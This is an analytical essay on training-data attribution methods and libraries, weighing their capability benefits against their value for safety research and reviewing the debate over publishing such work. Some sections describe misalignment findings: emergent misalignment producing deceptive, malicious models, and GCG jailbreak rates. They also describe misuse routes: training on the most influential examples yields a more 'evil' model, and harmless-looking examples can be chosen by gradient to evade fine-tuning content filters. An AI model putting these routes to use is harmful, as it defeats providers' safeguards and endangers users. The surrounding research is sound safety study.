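Liu and colleagues tested dattri-LLM's online selection method, which Pingbang Hu and co-authors devised. The method chooses data while the model trains, so it needs no separate scoring run. At each step, the library computes the gradient of every example in the batch, takes its dot product with the gradient of a target example, and removes the lower-scoring half of the batch before the model updates. One version ranks the examples once for the whole model, while the other ranks them separately in each layer, so an example can contribute to some layers and not others.

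The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, but the target task was SAMSum, which asks for summaries of chat conversations. Each batch had eight examples, and the target examples came from a pool of only 16. The measure was perplexity on 500 unseen SAMSum examples. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens.

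| Training | All examples | Half dropped, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 6.31 | 5.11 |
| LoRA | 6.31 | 4.87 |

The reductions, 19 and 23 per cent, are large, and both versions of the method beat training on everything. But the test strongly favours selection. Most Alpaca examples have nothing to do with summarising chats, and the model trained on all of them got worse at SAMSum as training went on. A selection method can therefore beat full training just by limiting that decline. A developer could also limit it by stopping training earlier, which takes less compute, or by training on data closer to the task.

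Liu and colleagues did not report a run that dropped a random half of each batch, or one that chose examples by embedding similarity, so it is uncertain how much the gradients themselves help. A fairer test would start with a training mixture that already improves performance on the target task and measure whether selection improves it further.

Selection also slowed training. A step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89, and only half the examples contributed to it, so each example used took more than three times as long. The original implementation took 154 milliseconds per step, so the library made the method slightly faster without changing how well it works. The method needs no curvature estimate.

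### Removing the lowest-ranked text

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether better attribution leads to better selection. They used GPT2-small and 232,585 blocks of WikiText, with ten validation passages as queries. For each passage, they removed the blocks that LoRIF or LoGra ranked highest or lowest, retrained the model with three random seeds, and measured perplexity on that passage. The table shows the change in perplexity compared with training on all the blocks.

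| Share removed | Lowest-ranked, LoRIF | Lowest-ranked, LoGra | Highest-ranked, LoRIF | Highest-ranked, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.68 | −0.60 | +2.87 | +2.77 |
| 10% | −2.65 | −2.50 | +7.87 | +7.63 |
| 25% | −4.25 | −4.14 | +13.11 | +12.71 |

Removing the lowest-ranked text lowered perplexity even though the model then trained on less data for fewer steps. Training for fewer steps usually makes a model worse, so the removed text was probably unhelpful for the passage. However, Li and colleagues did not compare this with removing text at random, and they selected data for one 512-token passage at a time. A developer wants a model that is good at thousands of things, and some of the text removed for one passage may be essential for others.

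The difference between the two methods matters more for the value of a new release. LoRIF's most accurate setting has a higher LDS than LoGra's, but its perplexity reduction was only 2.5 per cent larger with a quarter of the data removed, 6 per cent larger with a tenth removed and 12 per cent larger with a hundredth removed. With 128 blocks removed, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who already had LoGra would get most of the benefit without LoRIF.

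### Influential examples against random ones

Some researchers doubt that influence scores select useful data at all. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), Zhe Li and co-authors (not the LoRIF group) found that the scores performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse curvature, fine-tuning runs that had not converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Of these three problems, better curvature code could fix only the approximation errors.

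*From Reweighting to Rewriting* examines that third problem in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on the same 64,000 instruction examples. The researchers used Kronfluence to compute EK-FAC scores for abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They picked the 1,600 examples expected to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 expected to discourage it most. They then either doubled the weight of these examples or deleted them, and retrained the models from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

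Neither change had a reliable effect. The models often abstained at the same rate as after the same change to random examples, and sometimes the rate moved in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted. Using other weights, or halving or doubling the number of examples, produced no consistent trend.

The researchers then replaced the responses in the same examples but kept the questions. When they used refusals to answer as the new responses, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 abstained on 60 to 63 per cent of unanswerable questions, compared with 47 per cent after ordinary training and 50 per cent after the same change to random examples. However, the model also declined more questions it should have answered.

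They repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the results on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score means safer replies. OLMo 2 scored 0.841 after ordinary training.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to encourage refusal | Predicted to discourage refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
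| Replace responses with refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Replace responses with agreement | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that should encourage refusal lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the others raised it. These differences are small and may be noise, but a useful selection method should produce larger ones in the right direction. The influence scores helped identify where a new response would have the most effect, but they were a poor guide to which existing responses to keep.

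These results are hard to reconcile with the removal tests on WikiText and with the Cohere study, in which deleting high-scoring examples lowered a model's reading-comprehension accuracy far more than deleting random ones. The different targets may explain part of the discrepancy. Influence scores predict changes in log-probability, and the WikiText test measured almost exactly that. Abstention is a broad behavior, and if many examples teach it, a model can still learn it from the rest after a developer deletes 1,600. The Cohere test also removed a quarter of the training data, ten times the share in the abstention test.

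The negative result doesn't rule out gains on mathematics or coding, because abstention and refusal are not capabilities in the usual sense. The positive result from rewriting doesn't mean that rewriting would improve those skills either. A model can learn to decline a question from a stock sentence, but someone has to write correct solutions to teach it mathematics. The smallest OLMo model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 38.7 per cent to between 35.5 and 37.1 per cent after every kind of rewriting, including the random ones.

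### Where a new release could still matter

More accurate influence estimates seem to improve data selection modestly. LoRIF has only a small advantage over LoGra on WikiText, and the successful online method uses plain dot products. Rewriting is an exception, where choosing examples by EK-FAC scores had larger and more lasting effects than using TRAK, dot products and several other methods. A method as accurate as MAGIC might also choose data for a short fine-tuning run much better than LoRIF does, though MAGIC's high LDS doesn't establish that.

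Reducing the compute needed for influence scoring could change more, particularly in pretraining, because it could make scoring worthwhile where it would otherwise use more compute than it saves. As a hypothetical example, suppose a laboratory already uses a good classifier, and influence scores would save a further 10 per cent of its training compute. The laboratory has four times as much text as it plans to train on. Scoring all of it with a model one-tenth the size would take 40 per cent of the training compute, a net loss of 30 per cent. Raising the saving from 10 to 11.2 per cent, the largest relative improvement in Li and colleagues' test, would still leave a net loss of 28.8 per cent. Scoring with a model one-hundredth the size would take only 4 per cent of the training compute, leaving a net gain of 6 per cent.

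It is uncertain whether such a small scorer would still choose well. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models shared 41.5 per cent of their top 1,600 examples and 49.5 per cent of their bottom 1,600, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. The smaller model's rankings still generally beat random selection when used to rewrite data for the other three models. This supports scoring with a model about a seventh of the size, at least for rewriting, but is little evidence for scoring with one a hundredth of the size.

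Premise 4 therefore applies fairly well to another library that computes the same gradients somewhat faster or ranks examples slightly better. Developers who fine-tune may gain a lot from selection when their data matches the task poorly, but public tools and simple dot products already provide much of that gain. The evidence on frontier pretraining is more limited. DsDm and MATES reported large savings on small models, Yin and Rush's 70-billion-parameter tests covered only fine-tuning, and the 2026 experiments described here stopped at 7 billion parameters. The premise would not cover a release that made it possible to score a whole pretraining corpus with little compute and showed that a large model trained on the result beat one trained on classifier-filtered text.

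## What safety research gains from the same releases

The no-uplift argument applies to benefits as well as harms. If public code already does the same job as a new release, safety researchers can use that code too, and if others would soon supply the method, safety researchers could get it from them. A group that calls its EK-FAC library harmless on these grounds can't also claim that it will do much for safety. A release favours safety only if, compared with capability researchers, safety researchers more often lack a substitute, would wait longer for one, or would gain more from the method.

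Most experiments that apply attribution to safety work date from 2025 and 2026. They mainly use attribution scores to decide which fine-tuning data to remove.

### Hazardous biological knowledge

Quirke and colleagues tried Bergson on hazardous knowledge using Deep Ignorance 7B, a model whose developers had filtered such material out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned it for about a thousand steps on 130 million tokens, 85 per cent of which came from text provided with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, for training models to forget that knowledge. They then used MAGIC to score every training token by how much it helped the model with the benchmark's biosecurity questions.

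When Quirke and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens and trained again, the loss on those questions rose by 0.062. Removing a random tenth raised it by only 0.003. The high-scoring tokens therefore mattered about 20 times as much as average ones, but the model kept most of what it had learned without them. If the loss is the usual negative log-probability of the right answer, a rise of 0.062 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 47 per cent. They compared MAGIC only with random removal, so keyword search or EK-FAC might have done nearly as well.

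Outside researchers could not have run this experiment with an older library, because no usable open version of MAGIC existed before Bergson. The benefit extends beyond safety, since reweighting the same tokens can also improve the model's score on the benchmark, according to the ethics statement.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect that Jan Betley and co-authors called emergent misalignment. They showed in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when asked about other subjects. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test for attribution because nothing in the insecure code resembles the later behaviour.

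Jaburi and co-authors used Bergson to trace emergent misalignment to its training data. They had no reference text for "misaligned" behaviour, so they built a query from replies scored by another model, which Bergson supports. According to Quirke and colleagues, filtering out the most influential examples reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier for harmful text. Attribution added little where the two did equally well, because WildGuard could have been used instead, but it should add more where harmful examples look harmless.

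Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed the query itself. An ordinary influence query is about one particular reply, so the top results often share its wording. For one test query, influence functions gave high scores to training data about legal terms and tax relief, simply because the query mentioned them. Kowal and colleagues instead used a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". If $h(x,\theta)$ is the activation on prompt $x$, the score becomes

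$$\text{influence}_v(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top h(x,\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m),$$

an estimate of how far extra weight on a training example would push the activation in that direction.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed solutions to maths problems. In all four cases, removing the highest-scoring examples made the model less "evil", as rated by another language model. They report that the new scores beat ordinary influence functions throughout, though they claim only comparable performance in their abstract.

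They also tested approximations that are more than 20 times as fast. The simplest, Vector Filter, needs no gradients and ranks examples by how strongly they activate the chosen direction in the base model. It worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test situations, and less well when they differed a lot. On OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, a model trained on the 5 per cent it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and gave fewer harmful replies. The full dataset had raised harmful replies by only about 2 per cent, so there was little harm to prevent. Still, a safety team that can express its concern as a direction in activation space may not need a gradient library.

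*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) looked for a rule about what makes examples harmful that researchers could publish for others to follow, but did not find a convincing one. Influence scores did identify examples that raised or lowered the rate of misalignment in retrained models. The scores correlated somewhat with rubric ratings of how wrong and assertive each example was, but filtering by the rubric worked less well than filtering by influence. The most influential examples also differed from model to model. A team that wants the benefit therefore apparently has to compute scores for its own model, unlike with the Cohere finding about procedural knowledge, and this makes usable public code more valuable.

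### The same scores can make a model worse

A developer who can find the examples that cause bad behaviour can also train on them. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the whole insecure-code dataset, its "evil" score was about 1 per cent. When they used only the most influential examples, the score was about 10 per cent. *Concept Influence* reports that training on the top 10 to 20 per cent of examples could produce a much more "evil" model than training on the full mixture.

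Using gradients to select harmless-looking training data adds little for someone who wants a harmful open model, because they can already fine-tune one on openly harmful text. The method is more useful to people who have to get past a content filter. In a 2024 study by Luxi He and co-authors, fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones raised the success rate of attacks on a model to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples. A company that screens customers' fine-tuning data for harmful content might not flag such examples.

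### Filtering a dataset of nearly a million examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used the same kind of signal as a defence. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful replies from a misaligned model. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

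They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, for similarity to about 43,000 unsafe replies from another public dataset. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to the unsafe replies and trained three small models on the rest. The table shows how often GCG, an attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request, got each model to comply.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
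|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| A fifth removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| A fifth removed by gradient similarity | 37% | 30% | 41% |

The models remained easy to attack, but they lost little of their ability on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The judge, which checked each example for unsafe content, made almost no difference. Most of the examples that the gradients flagged did not read as unsafe, and they included more Python error messages and simple word problems than the examples that remained. As a possible interpretation, Reddy and colleagues suggest that training on very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. They did not compare gradients with ordinary text-similarity scores, which would also have favoured examples resembling the unsafe replies, so some of the improvement may not depend on gradients.

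*Follow the Gradient* appeared in October 2026 and builds on LoRIF, which Li and colleagues had published that January. A safety project thus adopted part of a new attribution method within nine months. Reddy and colleagues kept LoRIF's compact storage format but dropped its curvature correction, and they got their main speedup of about 92 per cent by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of the scoring model.

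Reddy and colleagues could probably have used LoGra instead of LoRIF. With seven weight matrices in each of the four blocks and four bytes per number, the stored gradients for Tulu 3 need about 7 GB in LoRIF's format and 108 GB in LoGra's, and either fits on an ordinary disk. LoRIF did make it easy to compare examples with clusters of unsafe replies, and it may have given them the idea for the project.

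The project's own release may do more for people who lack an attribution tool. Reddy and colleagues published the filtered dataset and a web page where users can choose how much to remove and from which parts of the dataset. A team can train on the result without computing gradients for attribution. But the original dataset, Tulu 3, is public, so anyone can compare the two versions and recover the fifth of the data that was removed for being most similar to unsafe replies.

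### Who lacks a substitute

Most safety researchers outside the frontier laboratories have no private attribution code. If they resemble the "other developers" in the invented example of uplift, 60 per cent of them lack a substitute and would wait nine months for one, so a release gives researchers in this group access to the method $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$ months earlier on average. For frontier laboratories the figure was $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ months.

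The capability uplift in that example was 0.354 units of compute in total. The release would do more for safety than for capabilities if equipping all the outside safety researchers were worth at least $0.354/5.4$, or about 0.066 units a month. That is roughly a fifteenth of what the method would be worth to frontier laboratories if none of them had it. The comparison requires measuring safety research and saved compute on a common scale, and people disagree enormously about how to convert one into the other. But it does show that releasing a method could favour safety on balance even if the method were much less useful to safety researchers than to laboratories.

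Published work only modestly supports the assumption that outside safety researchers are short of tools. Two of Kowal's co-authors, Gonçalo Paulo and Louis Jaburi, also wrote Bergson, and Jaburi led the earlier study of emergent misalignment. Most of Reddy's co-authors work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data for other developers, and the team made its own adaptation of LoRIF. Neither group needed anyone else to write a library for them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which tested refusal and abstention, is a better example of researchers relying on a public tool, but it used Kronfluence, which anyone can still download.

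Safety researchers may gain more from the method itself than developers who want capable models. Those developers can often use a small classifier, because useful text tends to look like other useful text. Data that erodes a model's safety may have no recognisable features, as the judge's failure on Tulu 3 suggests, and then fewer alternatives to attribution take little compute. Vector Filter is one of them, but it does worse where the training data and the resulting behaviour differ most, which is also where a content filter is least likely to help.

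But the gains are not yet dependable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports that simply deleting or reweighting influential examples changed little, and Rosser and Lee's filtering did little better. Outside research makes a frontier model safer only if the model's developer applies the findings, and the developer's own safety teams may already have private influence-function code.

### The debate over publishing interpretability research

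Researchers have argued over a similar trade-off in mechanistic interpretability. In April 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether such work might advance capabilities faster than alignment. They thought the answer varied by project, and proposed weighing how easily each one advances alignment against how much it could advance capabilities. They would show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely.

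Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could increase capabilities. It could directly produce a better model, though they knew of no attempt that had succeeded. It could inspire other research, and they cite two capability papers whose authors confirmed that they were motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, a mechanism by which models continue earlier patterns. It could also give developers tools that speed up ordinary improvement. This third route is the most relevant to attribution, because a developer who can trace a fault to its data can fix it and try again sooner.

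They put new fundamental insights at the risky end of the scale and further evidence for a known finding at the safe end, where another implementation of EK-FAC would presumably belong. But they also expected a few publications to have most of the impact, so five harmless releases would be poor evidence that a sixth, much more important one would be harmless too. This worry differs from the accumulation objection, which is that many small releases add up.

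Nate Soares, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay open indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would stop it growing. But if it ever became good enough to matter, he expected it to produce serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. He therefore thought researchers should close their work before that point and share it within a network of people from different organisations who have promised not to use it to advance capabilities. He considered it much more important to keep direct capability research private than to close interpretability research.

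A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing greatly helps interpretability relative to capabilities because so few people work on the former and so many on the latter. This argument works better for insights than for tools. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities. An insight that saves each field one researcher-year in total speeds up safety by 1 per cent and capabilities by 0.01 per cent. But a library that saves every user a week speeds up both fields by about 2 per cent if everyone in them uses it. A library helps safety relatively more only if a larger share of safety researchers lacks a substitute or if each of them gains more from it.

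Other participants doubted that the two kinds of progress can be separated. Lucius, a researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan invited to respond, expected that anyone who understood a language model well enough to align it could also build much better ones. A commenter on the post called it "all one tech tree" and compared it to quantum mechanics, which did not divide into separate branches for reactors and bombs. The commenter also suspected that controlling a powerful system is harder than creating one, so people would learn to build it on the way to learning to align it.

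With influence functions, the same stored gradients can select data that improves a benchmark or data that makes a model unsafe, depending on the query. Reddy and colleagues chose the settings for their safety filter using a maths benchmark, by testing how well the gradients predicted which questions a model would newly answer correctly after training, so the filter might well have been useful for improving mathematical ability too.

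James Payor, another commenter, thought people overestimated the benefits of publishing beyond a local group. In his view, interpretability gives researchers "slack", a better grasp of what networks are doing, which capability researchers then use up by building more complicated networks.

The commenter 1a3orn, replying to Soares's post, thought that arguments for secrecy treat interpretability too much as a matter of theoretical insight. Interpretability also produces tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes. 1a3orn expected good public tools to speed up capabilities, perhaps by six months over five years, but preferred that to slower progress with few people able to look inside their models.

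The history of attribution libraries supports 1a3orn's point about use. When Quirke and colleagues ran the older libraries, they found that dattri's EK-FAC failed on transformers without a patch, and that Kronfluence's function for splitting a model broke when some parameters were frozen. Private code gets fewer such checks, and an attribution score is worth acting on only if the code that produced it is correct.

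Some of the invited researchers thought publication was the wrong decision to focus on. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, argued that most research that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing. He worried more about a field that rewards people for improving models instead of understanding them. Stephen Casper also advised against work that seems too risky to publish, and doubted that interpretability was the best category to single out. Nanda's concern would apply to an attribution library that its developers judge mainly by how much it improves benchmark scores.

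### Which uses come first

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors proposed differential technology development, a principle for technologies that affect one another's risks. Under this principle, governments and funders should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, rather than judge each one alone. They can delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward safety measures, defences and less dangerous substitutes.

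Developing safe technology before risky technology is easier when the two are separate. Influence functions serve both purposes, so a group can change the order only by choosing what to release alongside them. A filtered dataset like the one from Tulu 3 mostly helps people who want safer models. A general method for scoring a whole corpus with little compute would help a laboratory choose pretraining data immediately, while a safety team would still need a good query and access to the data.

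*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* argues that talk of differential progress often reduces a complicated situation to single quantities that people then try to maximise. It suggests distinguishing improvements within the current approach to AI from discoveries that lead to a new one. Influence code mainly helps improve the kinds of model developers already train, so people who fear faster progress with current methods have more reason to worry about this code than people who fear a breakthrough to a new approach.

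In 2024, Cheng and colleagues considered the overall effect of attribution. They thought it might noticeably improve capability research and thereby increase large-scale risks, but might also "eventually" be highly valuable for alignment, and they put it in the same category as support for mechanistic interpretability. They did not expect its uses in society, such as paying royalties to writers or auditing training data, to greatly reduce large-scale risks.

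"Eventually" suggests that the main safety benefits would come after the capability gains, although Cheng and colleagues gave no dates for either. The published work has roughly followed that order. LESS, DsDm and MATES used attribution to train better models in 2024, and most of the experiments on misalignment came in the next two years, partly because nobody had described emergent misalignment until 2025.

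If the capability gains come first, holding back a method looks more attractive, because the early effect of a release would be mostly harmful. But the later benefits may depend on years of public use, as 1a3orn's argument implies, and a delay would postpone those too. It would postpone them less if researchers could gain the same experience with existing libraries, as they clearly can for EK-FAC. Another year of practice may be worth a good deal more for methods like MAGIC, which few people outside Bergson's own team have yet used in published safety work.
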